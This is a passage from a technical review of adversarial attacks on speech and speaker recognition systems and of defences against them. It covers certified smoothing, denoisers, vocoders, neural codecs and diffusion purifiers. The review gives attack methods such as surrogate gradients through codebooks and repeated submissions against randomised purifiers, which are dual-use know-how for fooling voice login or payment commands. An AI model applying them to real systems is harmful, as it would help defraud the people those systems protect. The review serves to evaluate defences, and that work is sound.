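Targeted attacks became much harder. With training, voting and the stronger noise, the attacker had to make the change 19 decibels louder, or about nine times larger in amplitude, than against the undefended recogniser. The attack still produced the target phrase almost word for word, which is expected when there is no limit on loudness.

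Olivier and Raj conclude that their defence succeeds against all attacks that use inaudible distortion. The table supports this for targeted attacks but not for untargeted ones. They regard changes more than 20 to 25 decibels quieter than the speech as hard to hear, yet under the untargeted attack at 25 decibels, every defended version had a WER of 56% or more, which would make captions unusable. Even at 35 decibels, the attack raised the best version's WER from 9% to 31%.

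The fourth and fifth rows show that voting added almost no robustness. Voting helps on clean speech, where it corrects some of the errors that the noise causes. The protection comes from the noise, which also accounts for much of the protection when diffusion models purify speech.

The enhancement versions may be weaker than they look. Olivier and Raj used the crude surrogate gradient for the filter, a method that has made other defences appear stronger than they were. Sixteen draws may also be too few, since attacks in Chen and colleagues' tests of added noise kept improving up to about 50 draws.

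Two related studies used noise without voting. Żelasko and colleagues trained the Transformer on noise and also added noise at σ = 0.01. This lowered its WER under a single-step attack at ε = 0.01 from 65.3% to 16.4%, but raised its clean WER from 4.4% to 5.6%. The same defence helped DeepSpeech 2 much less, and at ε = 0.0001 it raised that model's WER under attack. Olivier and Raj point out that these attacks were not adaptive.

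Joshi, Kataria and colleagues (2022) did use adaptive attacks in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning*, against a Conformer with weaker noise (σ = 0.001). Under a seven-step attack at ε = 0.001, the noise lowered WER from 25.9% to 10.5%. At ε = 0.01 it did not help, and WER was 65.7% with noise and 63.6% without. A 500-step targeted attack came closer to its target phrase when the recogniser added noise, with the WER measured against the attacker's text falling from 40.7% to 16.4%.

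None of these results is a guarantee, but Olivier and Raj proved that one is possible for transcripts. They turned transcription into the yes-or-no question of whether the WER between the transcript of a noisy copy and a chosen sentence s is below a limit k. If the answer is yes with probability p greater than 0.5, it remains yes for more than half of the noisy copies after any change smaller than R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

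They did not calculate this radius for any recording, because tens of thousands of runs per sentence took too long on their hardware. The guarantee would also allow some dangerous errors. In the command "transfer fifty pounds to anna", replacing "fifty" with "fifteen" changes one word in five, a WER of 20%, so a certificate that allows any WER below 25% would permit it.

### Certified speaker recognition

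Identifying a speaker from a list is closer to the problem that Cohen and colleagues solved, since the set of answers is fixed. But most speaker recognition networks turn a recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the voice, and the system then finds the enrolled speaker with the closest embedding. *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) notes that this design doesn't produce the probability for each speaker that ordinary smoothing needs, and instead applies smoothing to a classifier of speakers' gender.

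Korzh, Karimov and colleagues (2025), in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*, certify the embedding system directly:

1. Add noise to many copies of the recording, compute an embedding for each and average them to get g(x).
2. Find the two enrolled speakers whose stored embeddings, c₁ and c₂, lie closest to this average.
3. Calculate how far the average leans towards c₁ rather than c₂, as a number between 0 and 1: φ = 1/2 + ⟨g(x), c₁ − c₂⟩ / (2‖c₁ − c₂‖), where the angle brackets denote the dot product.
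4. Certify the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(φ), after replacing φ with a safe lower estimate.

Any change smaller than R leaves c₁ as the closest speaker. The main experiments used σ = 0.01, three-second recordings and 1,118 enrolled speakers. The method used up to 100,000 noisy copies per recording and took about 30 seconds with one network and 120 seconds with another.

With these settings, the charts of certified accuracy extend only to a radius of about 0.004. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 48,000 samples in three seconds of audio, alters each sample by less than 0.00002. The smallest step in a 16-bit recording is 0.00003, so rounding the file to 16 bits could erase the change. With five times as much noise, the charts extend to between 0.010 and 0.015, depending on the network, but the system is less accurate.

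When Korzh and colleagues tested the models with projected gradient descent and other attacks, the models resisted changes much larger than the certified radius. The smallest change that would fool them is therefore larger than that radius, but it is probably smaller than these tests suggest, because the researchers acknowledge that stronger attacks exist.

The guarantee's overall level of confidence is also too low. Korzh and colleagues set the risk of error at 0.1% for each estimate, but the method needs one estimate per enrolled speaker and one more for φ. Their formula for the overall risk is 1 − (1 − α)^(K+1), where α is the risk per estimate and K is the number of speakers. With α = 0.001 and K = 1,118, the formula gives 67%. The actual failure rate is probably far lower, because the estimates are cautious, but a stated risk of 67% is too high for a guarantee. An easy fix would be to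 set α to one in a million, which would reduce the overall risk to about 0.1%. Korzh and colleagues found that α had little effect on the radii within the range they tried.

The method does not cover speaker verification, because it compares the two closest speakers rather than comparing one speaker with a threshold. Each certificate also covers only one recording, so the system has to certify each new recording separately, even if the speaker is the same.

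### Why a radius is hard to compare

In *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) certified a model that recognises spoken keywords in one-second recordings, running it 10,000 times for each recording. With σ = 0.02, the median certified radius was 0.064, and the model gave a correct, certified answer for 92.1% of recordings.

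This radius seems much larger than those in the speaker study because Park and colleagues first amplified every recording to the same high average level, at which the norm of a one-second recording is about 126. The certified change was 66 decibels quieter than the speech, or 84 decibels quieter at the lowest noise level, σ = 0.0025. Successful attacks on speech systems are often only about 30 decibels quieter than the speech, which makes them more than 60 times larger than the largest of these certified changes.

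More noise could probably have given the model a larger certified radius without reducing accuracy. At every noise level, the median radius was exactly the maximum that 10,000 runs can certify, so for at least half of the recordings the model must have given the same answer for every noisy copy. Accuracy also stayed between 92.1% and 92.7% as the noise increased eightfold.

The certificate also depends on where the system adds the noise. Smoothing a mel spectrogram gives a certified radius for changes to the spectrogram, which does not convert directly into a radius for the waveform. If the system clips loud samples after adding noise, the certificate covers the model and the clipping together. With σ = 0.0025, clipping lowered certified accuracy on keywords from 92.3% to 80.1%. Park and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report the radius relative to the signal and to state every processing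 step before and after the noise.

### What the guarantee is worth

According to the 2023 survey, most complete defences work only against known attacks. Smoothing addresses this weakness better than any defence so far, because a certificate covers every attack inside its radius, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Tramèr and colleagues defeated the temporal dependency test with a better attack, but no attack inside the radius can change a correctly certified answer. The proof also makes no assumptions about the recogniser, so a company can replace its model and certify the new one in the same way.

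But attackers have no reason to stay inside the certified radius. The burst of sound that silences Whisper and the attack on speech features can both lie far outside any radius certified so far, although listeners still understand the speech. Echo in a room also adds delayed copies of the voice that are much stronger than the changes these certificates allow.

Even harmless changes can fall outside the certified radius. Turning up the volume by 1% is inaudible, but in a system that does not adjust volume first, it changes the waveform by about 20 times the largest median radius in the keyword study. The model would almost certainly give the same answer, but the certificate does not guarantee this. Euclidean distance is a poor measure of what people hear, so a larger radius alone would not solve the problem.

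Smoothing offers no protection against replayed recordings or cloned voices. A thief who plays back a genuine recording of a customer does not need to alter it, and smoothing would make the system recognise the customer's voice more reliably.

*Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2021), which deals with speaker recognition, uses smoothing without a certificate because it also worked well against attacks that limit the change to each sample. Without the certificate, smoothing loses its one advantage over other defences.

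## Rebuilding speech with a second neural network: denoisers, vocoders and codecs

Random noise masks the speech as well as the adversarial change. A developer can instead put a second neural network in front of the recogniser to rebuild every recording as clean speech. A denoiser estimates the clean recording behind a noisy one. A vocoder generates a new waveform from a description of the sound. A neural codec compresses the recording into a short list of learned codes, then decodes them back into audio.

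These methods are all forms of purification, because they process every input, attacked or not. They are meant as complete defences, and most can work with an existing recogniser. They are also the obvious test of the 2023 complaint that many countermeasures can themselves be attacked because they are neural networks.

### What the second network gives the attacker

When the defence C is itself a neural network, the chain rule gives the gradient that an informed attacker needs to attack the combined system f(C(x)):

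∇ₓL = J_C(x)ᵀ ∇_zL(f(z), y), where z = C(x)

Here J_C(x) describes how each sample that C produces depends on each sample it receives. Neural network training software computes this product automatically. An attacker who has the weights of both networks can therefore use projected gradient descent as before, although each step takes longer.

The second network, C, also makes the attack harder in one respect, because the adversarial change has to pass through it. If C discards most of the detail that misleads f, the attacker needs a larger change.

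### Denoisers

In *Perceptual-Based Deep-Learning Denoiser as a Defense against Adversarial Attacks on ASR Systems*, Sreeram, Mehlman and colleagues (2021) started with a public denoiser that removes background noise from speech. They trained it further to make its output match clean speech sample by sample, in its spectrogram, and according to another network that predicts whether people can hear a difference between two recordings.

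Sreeram and colleagues tested the denoiser on Kenansville, the attack that leaves out weak components of speech. With the distortion 20 decibels quieter than the speech, the denoiser lowered DeepSpeech's WER from 27.69% to 19.93%, and WER on clean speech rose only from 9.92% to 10.03%. Most of the benefit came from the public denoiser, which lowered WER under attack to 21.73% without the extra training. But Kenansville doesn't use gradients, and they left white-box attacks for later work, so their results provide little evidence for or against the 2023 complaint.

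Joshi and colleagues ran white-box attacks on a denoiser, using the same Conformer recogniser as in their tests of added noise. They first made many attacked recordings and trained the denoiser to turn each one back into the original. They then tried adversarial training with seven-step attacks computed through both the denoiser and the recogniser. They adjusted both networks in one version and only the denoiser in another.

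The table gives results for 100 recordings. The attackers knew both networks and tried to produce a chosen phrase, with ε = 0.01. The last column measures how far the output is from that phrase, so a high number means the attackers failed to produce it. All the defended systems also added faint random noise.

| System | WER, no attack | WER, 7 steps | WER, 500 steps | WER against attacker's phrase, 500 steps |
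|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4.53% | 63.63% | 97.81% | 40.71% |
| Denoiser trained on stored attacks | 4.63% | 40.61% | 94.05% | 55.40% |
| Adversarial training of recogniser, no denoiser | 4.97% | 40.42% | 68.84% | 91.07% |
| Adversarial training of both networks | 5.17% | 12.19% | 62.36% | 97.94% |
| Adversarial training of denoiser only | 5.70% | 10.29% | 25.40% | 100.05% |

The first denoiser looked useful against short attacks, lowering WER from 25.89% to 5.90% after seven steps at a smaller budget, ε = 0.001. Against 500 steps at ε = 0.01, it did almost nothing to recover the true transcript. It was trained on attacks against the recogniser alone, so it had not learned to remove changes designed to pass through a denoiser. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) describes a newer purifier likewise trained on attacks against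 the speaker model, which therefore needs the same kind of adaptive test.

Adversarially training only the denoiser gave by far the best result against long attacks. Joshi and colleagues froze the recogniser because they wanted to keep it from adapting too closely to attacked speech and expected the smaller denoiser to need less training. They do not establish why this gave more protection than training both networks.

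So a neural front end can withstand a fairly strong adaptive attack if its training includes such attacks. But at ε = 0.1, a clearly audible change, even the best system had a WER of 82.84%. At ε = 0.01, an attacker who only wanted to ruin the transcript could probably do more damage than the attacks in the table, because those were optimised to produce a particular phrase.

The extra training also makes a denoiser somewhat less general. Sreeram and colleagues could put their denoiser in front of any recogniser, while the best denoiser in the table learned to correct the mistakes of one recogniser under one type of attack. A company that changed its recogniser would probably have to retrain the denoiser.

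### A vocoder that replaces the waveform

The vocoder that Żelasko and colleagues tested, Parallel WaveGAN, discards the waveform it receives:

1. Compute a mel spectrogram of the recording.
2. Draw random noise as long as the recording.
3. Use a neural network, the generator, to turn the noise into speech that fits the spectrogram.

During training, a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish generated speech from real speech, while the generator learns to produce speech that the discriminator classifies as real. The generator also learns to match the spectrograms of real recordings. An adversarial change can affect the new waveform only if it alters the mel spectrogram, which discards some of the detail in the original audio. WaveGuard's mel reconstruction relies on the same loss of detail, but WaveGuard only compares transcripts, while the vocoder's output goes straight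 to the recogniser.

Żelasko and colleagues applied Qin and colleagues' targeted hiding attack to 100 recordings. The table gives the word error rate (WER) against the speaker's words and against the attacker's phrase. Only the attacker in the fourth row had access to the vocoder.

| System | No attack | Speaker's words, under attack | Attacker's phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 2, no defence | 10.9% | 102.4% | 5.1% |
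| With vocoder | 14.1% | 48.0% | 101.8% |
| With vocoder and training on noise | 17.0% | 37.2% | 102.4% |
| Same defence, attacked together with the recogniser | 17.5% | 97.6% | 93.0% |
| Transformer, no defence | 4.4% | 102.6% | 4.0% |
| With vocoder and training on noise | 5.2% | 15.8% | 101.7% |

When the attacker could not use the vocoder's gradients, the Transformer recovered most of the true transcript. DeepSpeech 2 did less well, partly because it had not been trained on generated speech. Training it on recordings passed through the vocoder lowered its WER on clean speech to 11.3%.

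Żelasko and colleagues conclude that the vocoder still seems to keep the attacker's phrase out of the output when the attacker targets both networks. The fourth row supports this, since the output had little in common with the phrase. But WER against the speaker's words rose to 97.6%, almost as high as without a defence. The vocoder might therefore have stopped a false payment command, but it could not keep captions readable.

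For very small changes, the defended system did worse than the undefended one. With ε = 0.0001 and a seven-step attack on both networks, the defended system's WER was 32.9%, compared with 15.2% for the original DeepSpeech 2. Much of this increase came from the defence itself, which also made clean speech harder to recognise.

The attack may also have failed to produce the attacker's phrase because it was too weak. Its two stages ran for at most 100 and 25 steps, and Żelasko and colleagues had chosen these settings to work well on the undefended recogniser. Attacking two networks together is harder and may need more steps. The researchers ran this joint test only on DeepSpeech 2, because running it on the Transformer took too much computation.

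### How a neural codec compresses speech

An attacker can compute gradients through a vocoder, but one step in a neural codec has no useful gradient. The codec's encoder network E turns each short stretch of sound into a vector. The step without a useful gradient then replaces that vector with entries from learned lists, called codebooks, and a decoder network turns the entries back into sound.

Most recent codecs choose the entries by residual vector quantisation:

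- Start with r₁ = E(x).
- For each codebook k, choose the entry qₖ nearest to rₖ.
- Pass on the remaining error, rₖ₊₁ = rₖ − qₖ, to the next codebook.
- After N codebooks, give the decoder the sum q₁ + q₂ + ... + q_N.

Suppose the encoder's output is a single number, 7.3, and the first codebook contains 0, 5 and 10. The nearest entry is 5, which leaves an error of 2.3. If the second codebook contains -2, 0 and 2, the nearest entry to that error is 2, so the decoder receives 5 + 2 = 7 instead of 7.3. A third codebook with finer values would bring the sum closer to the original.

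A codec with few codebooks removes more of an adversarial change but also more of the speech, while one with many codebooks preserves both.

Like rounding, choosing the nearest entry leaves no useful gradient. If an attacker raises 7.3 to 7.4, the codec chooses the same entries and the decoder still receives 7. The output changes only when the input moves far enough to alter a choice, and then it jumps. With the first codebook alone, moving from 7.4 to 7.6 changes the output from 5 to 10. An attacker can't predict that jump from the gradient, so the search has no direction to follow.

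### Results that looked too good

Prescott and colleagues tested three existing codecs, EnCodec, DAC and Mimi, with 2 to 32 codebooks. The attackers used 100 steps of projected gradient descent to try to cause as many errors as possible.

Against the non-adaptive attack, a middle number of codebooks worked best. With too few, the codec damaged the speech, and with too many, it preserved more of the attack. The table gives Whisper's WER under this attack and under a standard adaptive attack. The adaptive attack used the crude surrogate gradient, which treats the codec as if it left the recording unchanged, and averaged it over eight slightly noisy copies of the recording. The top row shows the attacks on Whisper without a codec.

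| Defence | Non-adaptive, ε = 0.001 | Adaptive, ε = 0.005 | Adaptive, ε = 0.01 | Adaptive, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.46% | 76.78% | 82.09% | 95.52% |
| MP3 | 19.59% | 59.15% | 104.69% | 107.46% |
| Opus | 19.22% | 21.87% | 32.57% | 55.08% |
| EnCodec, 6 codebooks | 10.53% | 7.10% | 11.15% | 24.66% |
| DAC, 6 codebooks | 11.07% | 7.03% | 8.70% | 16.09% |
| Mimi, 32 codebooks | 8.94% | 7.04% | 10.77% | 23.15% |

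In the non-adaptive test, the neural codecs left about half as many errors as MP3 and Opus. All the codecs used about 4.5 kilobits per second except MP3, which needed 8, so the neural codecs' advantage did not come from keeping more data. With wav2vec 2.0, MP3 raised WER under attack from 10.06% to 17.51% and Opus raised it to 16.66%, while the neural codecs lowered it to between 5.17% and 6.28%.

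The adaptive results at ε = 0.005 look even better, which is suspicious. Whisper made fewer errors even though the attacker had five times the budget and knew about the codec. An informed attacker can always ignore the codec and use the non-adaptive attack, so a good adaptive attack should do at least as much damage. This one must have missed changes within its budget that would have done more harm.

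Prescott and colleagues found further evidence of this by recording how much each attack raised the recogniser's loss during the search. With the crude surrogate, the loss rose only slightly, even at large budgets.

The gap between MP3 and the neural codecs in the adaptive columns is therefore hard to interpret. The crude surrogate approximates MP3 reasonably well but is a poor match for a codec that selects entries from codebooks, so the gap may exist only because the attack on MP3 was better.

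### A surrogate that follows the codebooks

For a stronger attack, Prescott and colleagues replaced the choice of one entry with a weighted average of all the entries in the codebook. The weight of entry e_j is

w_j = exp(−‖r − e_j‖² / τ) / Σₗ exp(−‖r − e_ℓ‖² / τ)

Near entries get large weights and distant ones get small weights. The temperature τ controls how evenly the formula spreads them.

In the example with 0, 5 and 10, and with τ = 1, an encoder output of 7.3 gives an average of about 5.6, and an output of 7.4 gives about 6.3. The strict choice would be 5 in both cases, but the attacker can see from the average that raising the output moves it towards the next entry. As τ falls, the average approaches the strict choice and the gradient shrinks again. At τ = 0.1, both outputs give almost exactly 5.

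As the search went on, the attack lowered τ from about 1 to 0.1 to make the approximation more accurate. The attacker used the average only to find the change. Prescott and colleagues then measured the WER with the real codec, which chose a single entry each time.

This attack raised the loss much further. At ε = 0.005, it caused substantially more errors than the other two attacks when the codec used a small or moderate number of codebooks. The apparent advantage of using a moderate number largely disappeared. In most combinations of codec and recogniser, adding codebooks now lowered WER or made little difference, although DAC with Whisper was an exception.

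A developer relying on the first test would have chosen a setting because it worked well against a weak attack. That setting could still help against attackers who do not know about the codec, but the test gave no reason to expect it to be the best one against attackers who do.

The study covers only untargeted attacks with a limit on each sample, the base-size versions of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0, and read English from LibriSpeech. It doesn't show how hard it would be to force a chosen phrase through a codec. Prescott and colleagues also used the same temperature schedule for every codec and say that their results are not the worst case, so a better-tuned attack could cause more errors.

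### When the true gradient misleads

An image experiment shows that a test of a defence can be unreliable even when the attacker can compute the true gradient. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) put learned compression models in front of image classifiers and attacked the two together. For one model, Hyperprior, the attack could compute gradients without a surrogate.

The classifier with Hyperprior identified 78.73% of ordinary images correctly. When attackers could change each colour value by up to 4/255 of its range, a ten-step attack using the true gradient left accuracy at 78.84%. The same attack computed on the classifier without Hyperprior lowered accuracy to 48.76%. When Räber and colleagues instead used gradients from a network they had trained to imitate Hyperprior, accuracy fell to 0.98%.

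They confirmed the cause by replacing Hyperprior's gradients with random numbers. The attack did about as well, so the true gradients had carried almost no useful information. Security researchers call this gradient masking. It defeats attacks that use gradients to search for adversarial changes, but the changes still exist and other search methods can find them.

Hyperprior also kept nearly the same accuracy when the attackers had four times the budget and 400 steps. This is another warning sign, because a defence that works by removing small changes should eventually let larger ones through.

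### What this means for the vocoder

The flaw in the standard test of neural codecs does not directly apply to the 2021 vocoder, because the vocoder has no codebooks and the joint attack on it used its true gradient. But *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, co-written by members of the same team, found that the same type of vocoder gave very different results with an approximate gradient than with a true one.

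That study placed the vocoder in front of a system that identifies 40 speakers. It also tested a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a spectrogram to a small set of numbers, then rebuilds it from them. The table gives the share of recordings the system identified correctly under a repeated gradient attack.

| Defence | Gradient | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | True | 2.3% | 0.0% |
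| Autoencoder | Approximate | 67.2% | 12.7% |
| Autoencoder | True | 35.3% | 1.3% |
| Vocoder | Approximate | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| Vocoder | True | 36.4% | 0.8% |

At ε = 0.01, the vocoder seemed to offer nearly perfect protection when attackers approximated its gradient, but not when they used the true one. The study also reports accuracy above 99% after as many as 100 steps, but those results seem to come from the approximate gradient too, and extra steps do not help an attack if the gradient points it in the wrong direction.

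Adding strong random noise before the vocoder raised accuracy under the true-gradient attack at ε = 0.01 to 86.7%. Noise without the vocoder raised it to 97.7% when the speaker network had been trained to handle the noise. The noise therefore probably provided most of the combined system's protection.

The vocoder helped even less with speaker verification. On clean recordings, it raised the equal error rate from 2.20% to 3.08%. Under attack at ε = 0.001, the rate was 50% with or without the vocoder, which is no better than guessing. Adding noise first lowered this to 27.89%, but raised the error rate on clean recordings to 21.29%, so the system would reject about one genuine user in five.

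These results make it unlikely that a vocoder alone protects a speech recogniser from an informed attacker who will accept any wrong transcript. The joint attack on DeepSpeech 2 had already shown much the same. The part of the earlier success that still stands is that a fairly short attack did not produce its chosen phrase. WaveGuard's mel reconstruction also resisted targeted attacks at first, but attackers later defeated it with a louder change to the audio. A longer attack on the vocoder, or one with a larger budget, might also succeed.

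### Does realistic output make attacks harder?

Räber and colleagues also found evidence in favour of neural reconstruction. They distinguish between distortion, which measures how far a rebuilt image is from the original, and realism, which measures how closely rebuilt images as a group resemble natural ones. For example, a compressor may lose the exact pattern of leaves on a tree and fill in different leaves that look natural. The rebuilt image is realistic even though many of its pixels are wrong.

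One compression model, CRDR, has a level of realism that can be changed directly. The table gives the classifier's accuracy against attackers who used the true gradient and could change each colour value by up to 4 steps out of 255.

| Attack steps | Low realism | High realism |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.14% | 62.02% |
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% |
| 50 | 9.38% | 23.30% |
| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% |
| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% |

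High realism more than doubled accuracy under the longest attack, partly because the high-realism version was more accurate on ordinary images to begin with. It also kept more of its original accuracy after 400 steps, 31% compared with 17% for the low-realism version.

Räber and colleagues argue that gradient masking does not explain the difference. Attacks with CRDR's true gradient usually worked better than attacks with surrogates, the reverse of the pattern with Hyperprior. Accuracy also fell almost to zero as they increased the attack budget. However, they found that the loss around an attacked image changed about as unevenly in one version as in the other, and much more unevenly in both than in the classifier alone, so some masking may affect both versions equally.

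They suggest that realistic reconstruction helps because it gives the classifier images like those it learned from, and because the invented detail can cover the adversarial change. An attack that only tried to make the compressor distort the image as much as possible was much less effective than an attack on the compressor and classifier together. The weak point was therefore the combination of the two networks, not just the compressor.

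The defence still failed on most attacked images. When Räber and colleagues added CRDR to eleven classifiers that already had strong defences, accuracy fell in every case.

Speech researchers do not seem to have run an equivalent test in which only realism varies. Parallel WaveGAN also aims for realism, since it is trained to produce speech that a discriminator cannot distinguish from real speech. In the speaker study, it kept accuracy well above the undefended level at ε = 0.001 but not at ε = 0.01. This result is consistent with a modest benefit from realism, but the loss of detail in the mel spectrogram could explain it equally well.

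Invented detail is also riskier in speech than in images, because a different consonant can change a word, while different leaves on a tree rarely change what a picture shows. If an attack pushed a realistic decoder from "fifty" towards "fifteen", the rebuilt recording might contain a clear, natural-sounding "fifteen", which the recogniser would transcribe correctly.

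## Purifying speech with diffusion models

Diffusion models purify speech by adding random noise to a recording until the noise covers the attacker's change, then using a neural network to remove the noise and, ideally, the change with it. Vocoders and neural codecs also try to rebuild clean speech, but without first covering the change. Most diffusion defences don't change the speech model they protect. Developers hope to recover the right output from attacked recordings this way, but have only partly succeeded.

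Developers originally built diffusion models to generate images and audio. A generator starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until a new image or recording appears. A purifier adds some noise to the recording it receives, then runs only the last few of these steps.

### Covering the attack with noise

The model adds noise in small steps, but a single formula gives the result after t steps:

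x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_noise

Here x is the recording, and ε_noise contains one random value per sample, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. ε_noise is unrelated to the perturbation budget ε. ᾱ_t is the product of (1 − β) over the first t steps, where β is the share of noise that each step mixes in. As t grows, ᾱ_t falls from close to 1 towards 0, so the speech gets quieter and the noise louder.

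DiffWave, a public audio model used in several of the studies below, has 200 steps. Based on its settings, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.010 after one step, 0.024 after three and 0.074 after ten. After three steps, the noise is about twelve times as large as an attack with ε = 0.002.

During training, a network ε_θ receives a noisy recording and the step number and learns to predict the noise, by minimising ‖ε_noise − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖². To purify a recording, the system goes back one step at a time:

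x_{t−1} = (x_t − β_t/√(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √(1 − β_t) + σ_t · z

The part in brackets subtracts some of the predicted noise. The last term adds a smaller amount of fresh noise z, which keeps the output random.

The network needs only ordinary recordings for training, so the developer does not have to know what attacks look like. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, support this with a proof that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of clean and attacked recordings shrinks as more steps of noise are added to both. This divergence is a standard measure of how far two distributions differ.

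Adding noise makes all recordings more alike, so it obscures the difference between "yes" and "no" as well as the attacker's changes. The developer therefore has to choose a diffusion time t large enough to mask the attack but small enough to preserve the words.

### AudioPure on single spoken words

Wu and colleagues based their system, AudioPure, on DiffPure, which purifies images. They placed DiffWave in front of a classifier that recognises spoken digits in recordings about a second long. The white-box attackers knew the purifier and computed gradients through it. One attack changed each sample by at most 0.002. Another limited only the total energy of the change, to that of a 0.002 change at every sample, so the attacker could concentrate the change in a few places.

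The table gives the accuracy after 100 steps of each attack, and after FAKEBOB, the black-box attack that estimates gradients from a system's outputs.

| Defence | No attack | Limit per sample | Limit on total energy | FAKEBOB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1% | 0% | 21% |
| Median smoothing | 100% | 1% | 0% | 21% |
| Adversarial training | 100% | 71% | 65% | 92% |
| AudioPure, 3 steps | 97% | 84% | 84% | 86% |

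The adversarial training used only attacks with a per-sample limit, and it protected less well against attacks without one. AudioPure did equally well against both, as one would hope from a defence not fitted to a particular attack. Adversarial training still did better than AudioPure against FAKEBOB.

AudioPure also protected four other classifiers without retraining them, with accuracies of 70% to 85% after 70 attack steps. In the same test, a denoiser that Wu and colleagues trained adversarially, using Joshi and colleagues' method, reached 41%, although they tuned it for only 1,000 steps. Purifying the spectrogram instead of the waveform was less effective, particularly against the energy-limited attack, where accuracy was 49%. On a second collection of keywords, for which Wu and colleagues tuned DiffWave further, accuracy was 91% on clean recordings and 61% after only ten attack steps.

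The next table shows how the best number of steps depends on the attack. It gives AudioPure's accuracy under a ten-step attack.

| Budget ε | 1 noise step | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 94% | 90% | 89% | 84% | 67% |
| 0.004 | 76% | 89% | 86% | 83% | 66% |
| 0.008 | 27% | 70% | 85% | 84% | 68% |
| 0.016 | 0% | 21% | 53% | 69% | 63% |

A single diffusion step works best against the smallest adversarial change but is useless against the largest. With ten steps, accuracy barely depends on the attack, so most of the errors must come from the purifier damaging the speech. Training the purifier requires no knowledge of attacks, but choosing the number of steps, t, requires guessing how large the attacker's change will be.

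With five steps, accuracy fell to 42% at ε = 0.03 and to zero at ε = 0.05. This decline is a good sign, and the image compressor Hyperprior did not show it.

### Doubts about the adaptive test

Computing a gradient through many denoising steps takes a lot of memory, because the software has to store the result of every step. Wu and colleagues avoided this with the adjoint method, which recalculates the intermediate results backwards from the output. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) explains that this method's gradient is exact in theory but in practice depends on a numerical solver, whose errors can make a defence look stronger than it is.

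This happened with DiffPure. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) reports that its accuracy was 74.38% when the attack used the adjoint method, but 46.84% when the attack used a surrogate that removed the same total noise in fewer, larger steps, so that ordinary gradient calculation fitted in memory. *ADBM* (2024) reports almost the same accuracy, 45.83%, under another attack designed to avoid the problem.

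AudioPure's 84% accuracy was measured with the same method that overestimated DiffPure's. Wu and colleagues showed that accuracy stopped falling after about 70 attack steps and that averaging the gradient over more random draws made little difference. But an attack with a poor gradient can also level off, leaving accuracy higher than a better attack would. AudioPure needs only three denoising steps, while DiffPure uses dozens, so computing its gradient directly should be easy. No published retest of the digit experiment seems to have done this, so the size of any error is unknown.

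Another difficulty is that randomness makes gradients noisy, and *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes the concern that this may amount to gradient masking. Randomness also gives the attacker more than one chance. *DiffHammer* (Wang et al., 2024) concentrates its attack on the noise draws for which purification is vulnerable, and accounts for the risk that an attacker submits the same input repeatedly. If an altered recording gets past the purifier on one draw in ten, an attacker who submits it ten times has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. Limiting attempts would help a voice-login system more than a transcription service.

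### From words to sentences

A digit classifier chooses among ten answers, so it can tolerate a lot of leftover noise. Kühne, Kitchen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition*, put the same public DiffWave model in front of DeepSpeech and tested this defence on 900 Common Voice sentences. They used Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack, computed without the purifier in place.

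The table gives results for the longest sentences, which last six to seven seconds. The last two columns are 100% minus the character error rate.

| Noise steps | Attacker's phrase produced | Character accuracy, clean | Character accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.33% | 86.07% | 24.67% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 73.99% | 35.58% |
| 2 | 0% | 64.84% | 40.05% |
| 3 | 0% | 57.86% | 43.94% |
| 5 | 0% | 47.46% | 44.39% |

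Two diffusion steps kept the attacker's exact phrase out of the transcript, which Kühne and colleagues conclude is a complete defence. But ordinary MP3 compression did the same when the attacker did not know it would be used. After two steps, the transcript of an attacked sentence still had an error rate of about 60%, and the error rate on clean sentences had risen from 14% to 35%. By the fifth step, clean and attacked recordings gave almost equally bad transcripts.

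Part of the damage probably comes from the purifier's training data. The public model was trained on recordings of single digits, and a model trained on whole sentences might preserve them better.

Kühne and colleagues also used the purifier as a detector. Like WaveGuard, their system compares the transcripts from before and after processing, and it raises an alarm when the character error rate between them exceeds 57%. With two noise steps, it caught 94% to 98% of attacked recordings without training on attacks. But it also flagged 19% to 24% of genuine recordings, because purification often changed the transcript of clean speech. Checking a sentence of six or seven seconds took 8.4 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

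Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) designed *WavePurifier*, which purifies audio for speech recognition services by treating frequency bands separately and running the diffusion model in several passes. They report lower word and character error rates than earlier methods. Because the extra passes make a full adaptive test computationally demanding, Kayhan and Yan (2026) left WavePurifier out of the adaptive comparison in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*.

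### Speaker verification and a trained purifier

A purifier for speaker verification must preserve the qualities that identify a voice, but not every word. Bai, Zhang and Li (2023) built one called DAP in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification for Speaker Verification*. They trained it on attacked recordings, which gives up one of the main attractions of diffusion purification, that it can be trained without them.

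They compared it with simply adding noise. The table gives equal error rates for 1,000 trials from VoxCeleb, a collection of speech from online videos. The attackers did not know about either defence.

| Defence | No attack | Attack limiting total energy | Attack limiting each sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83% | 91.68% | 92.13% |
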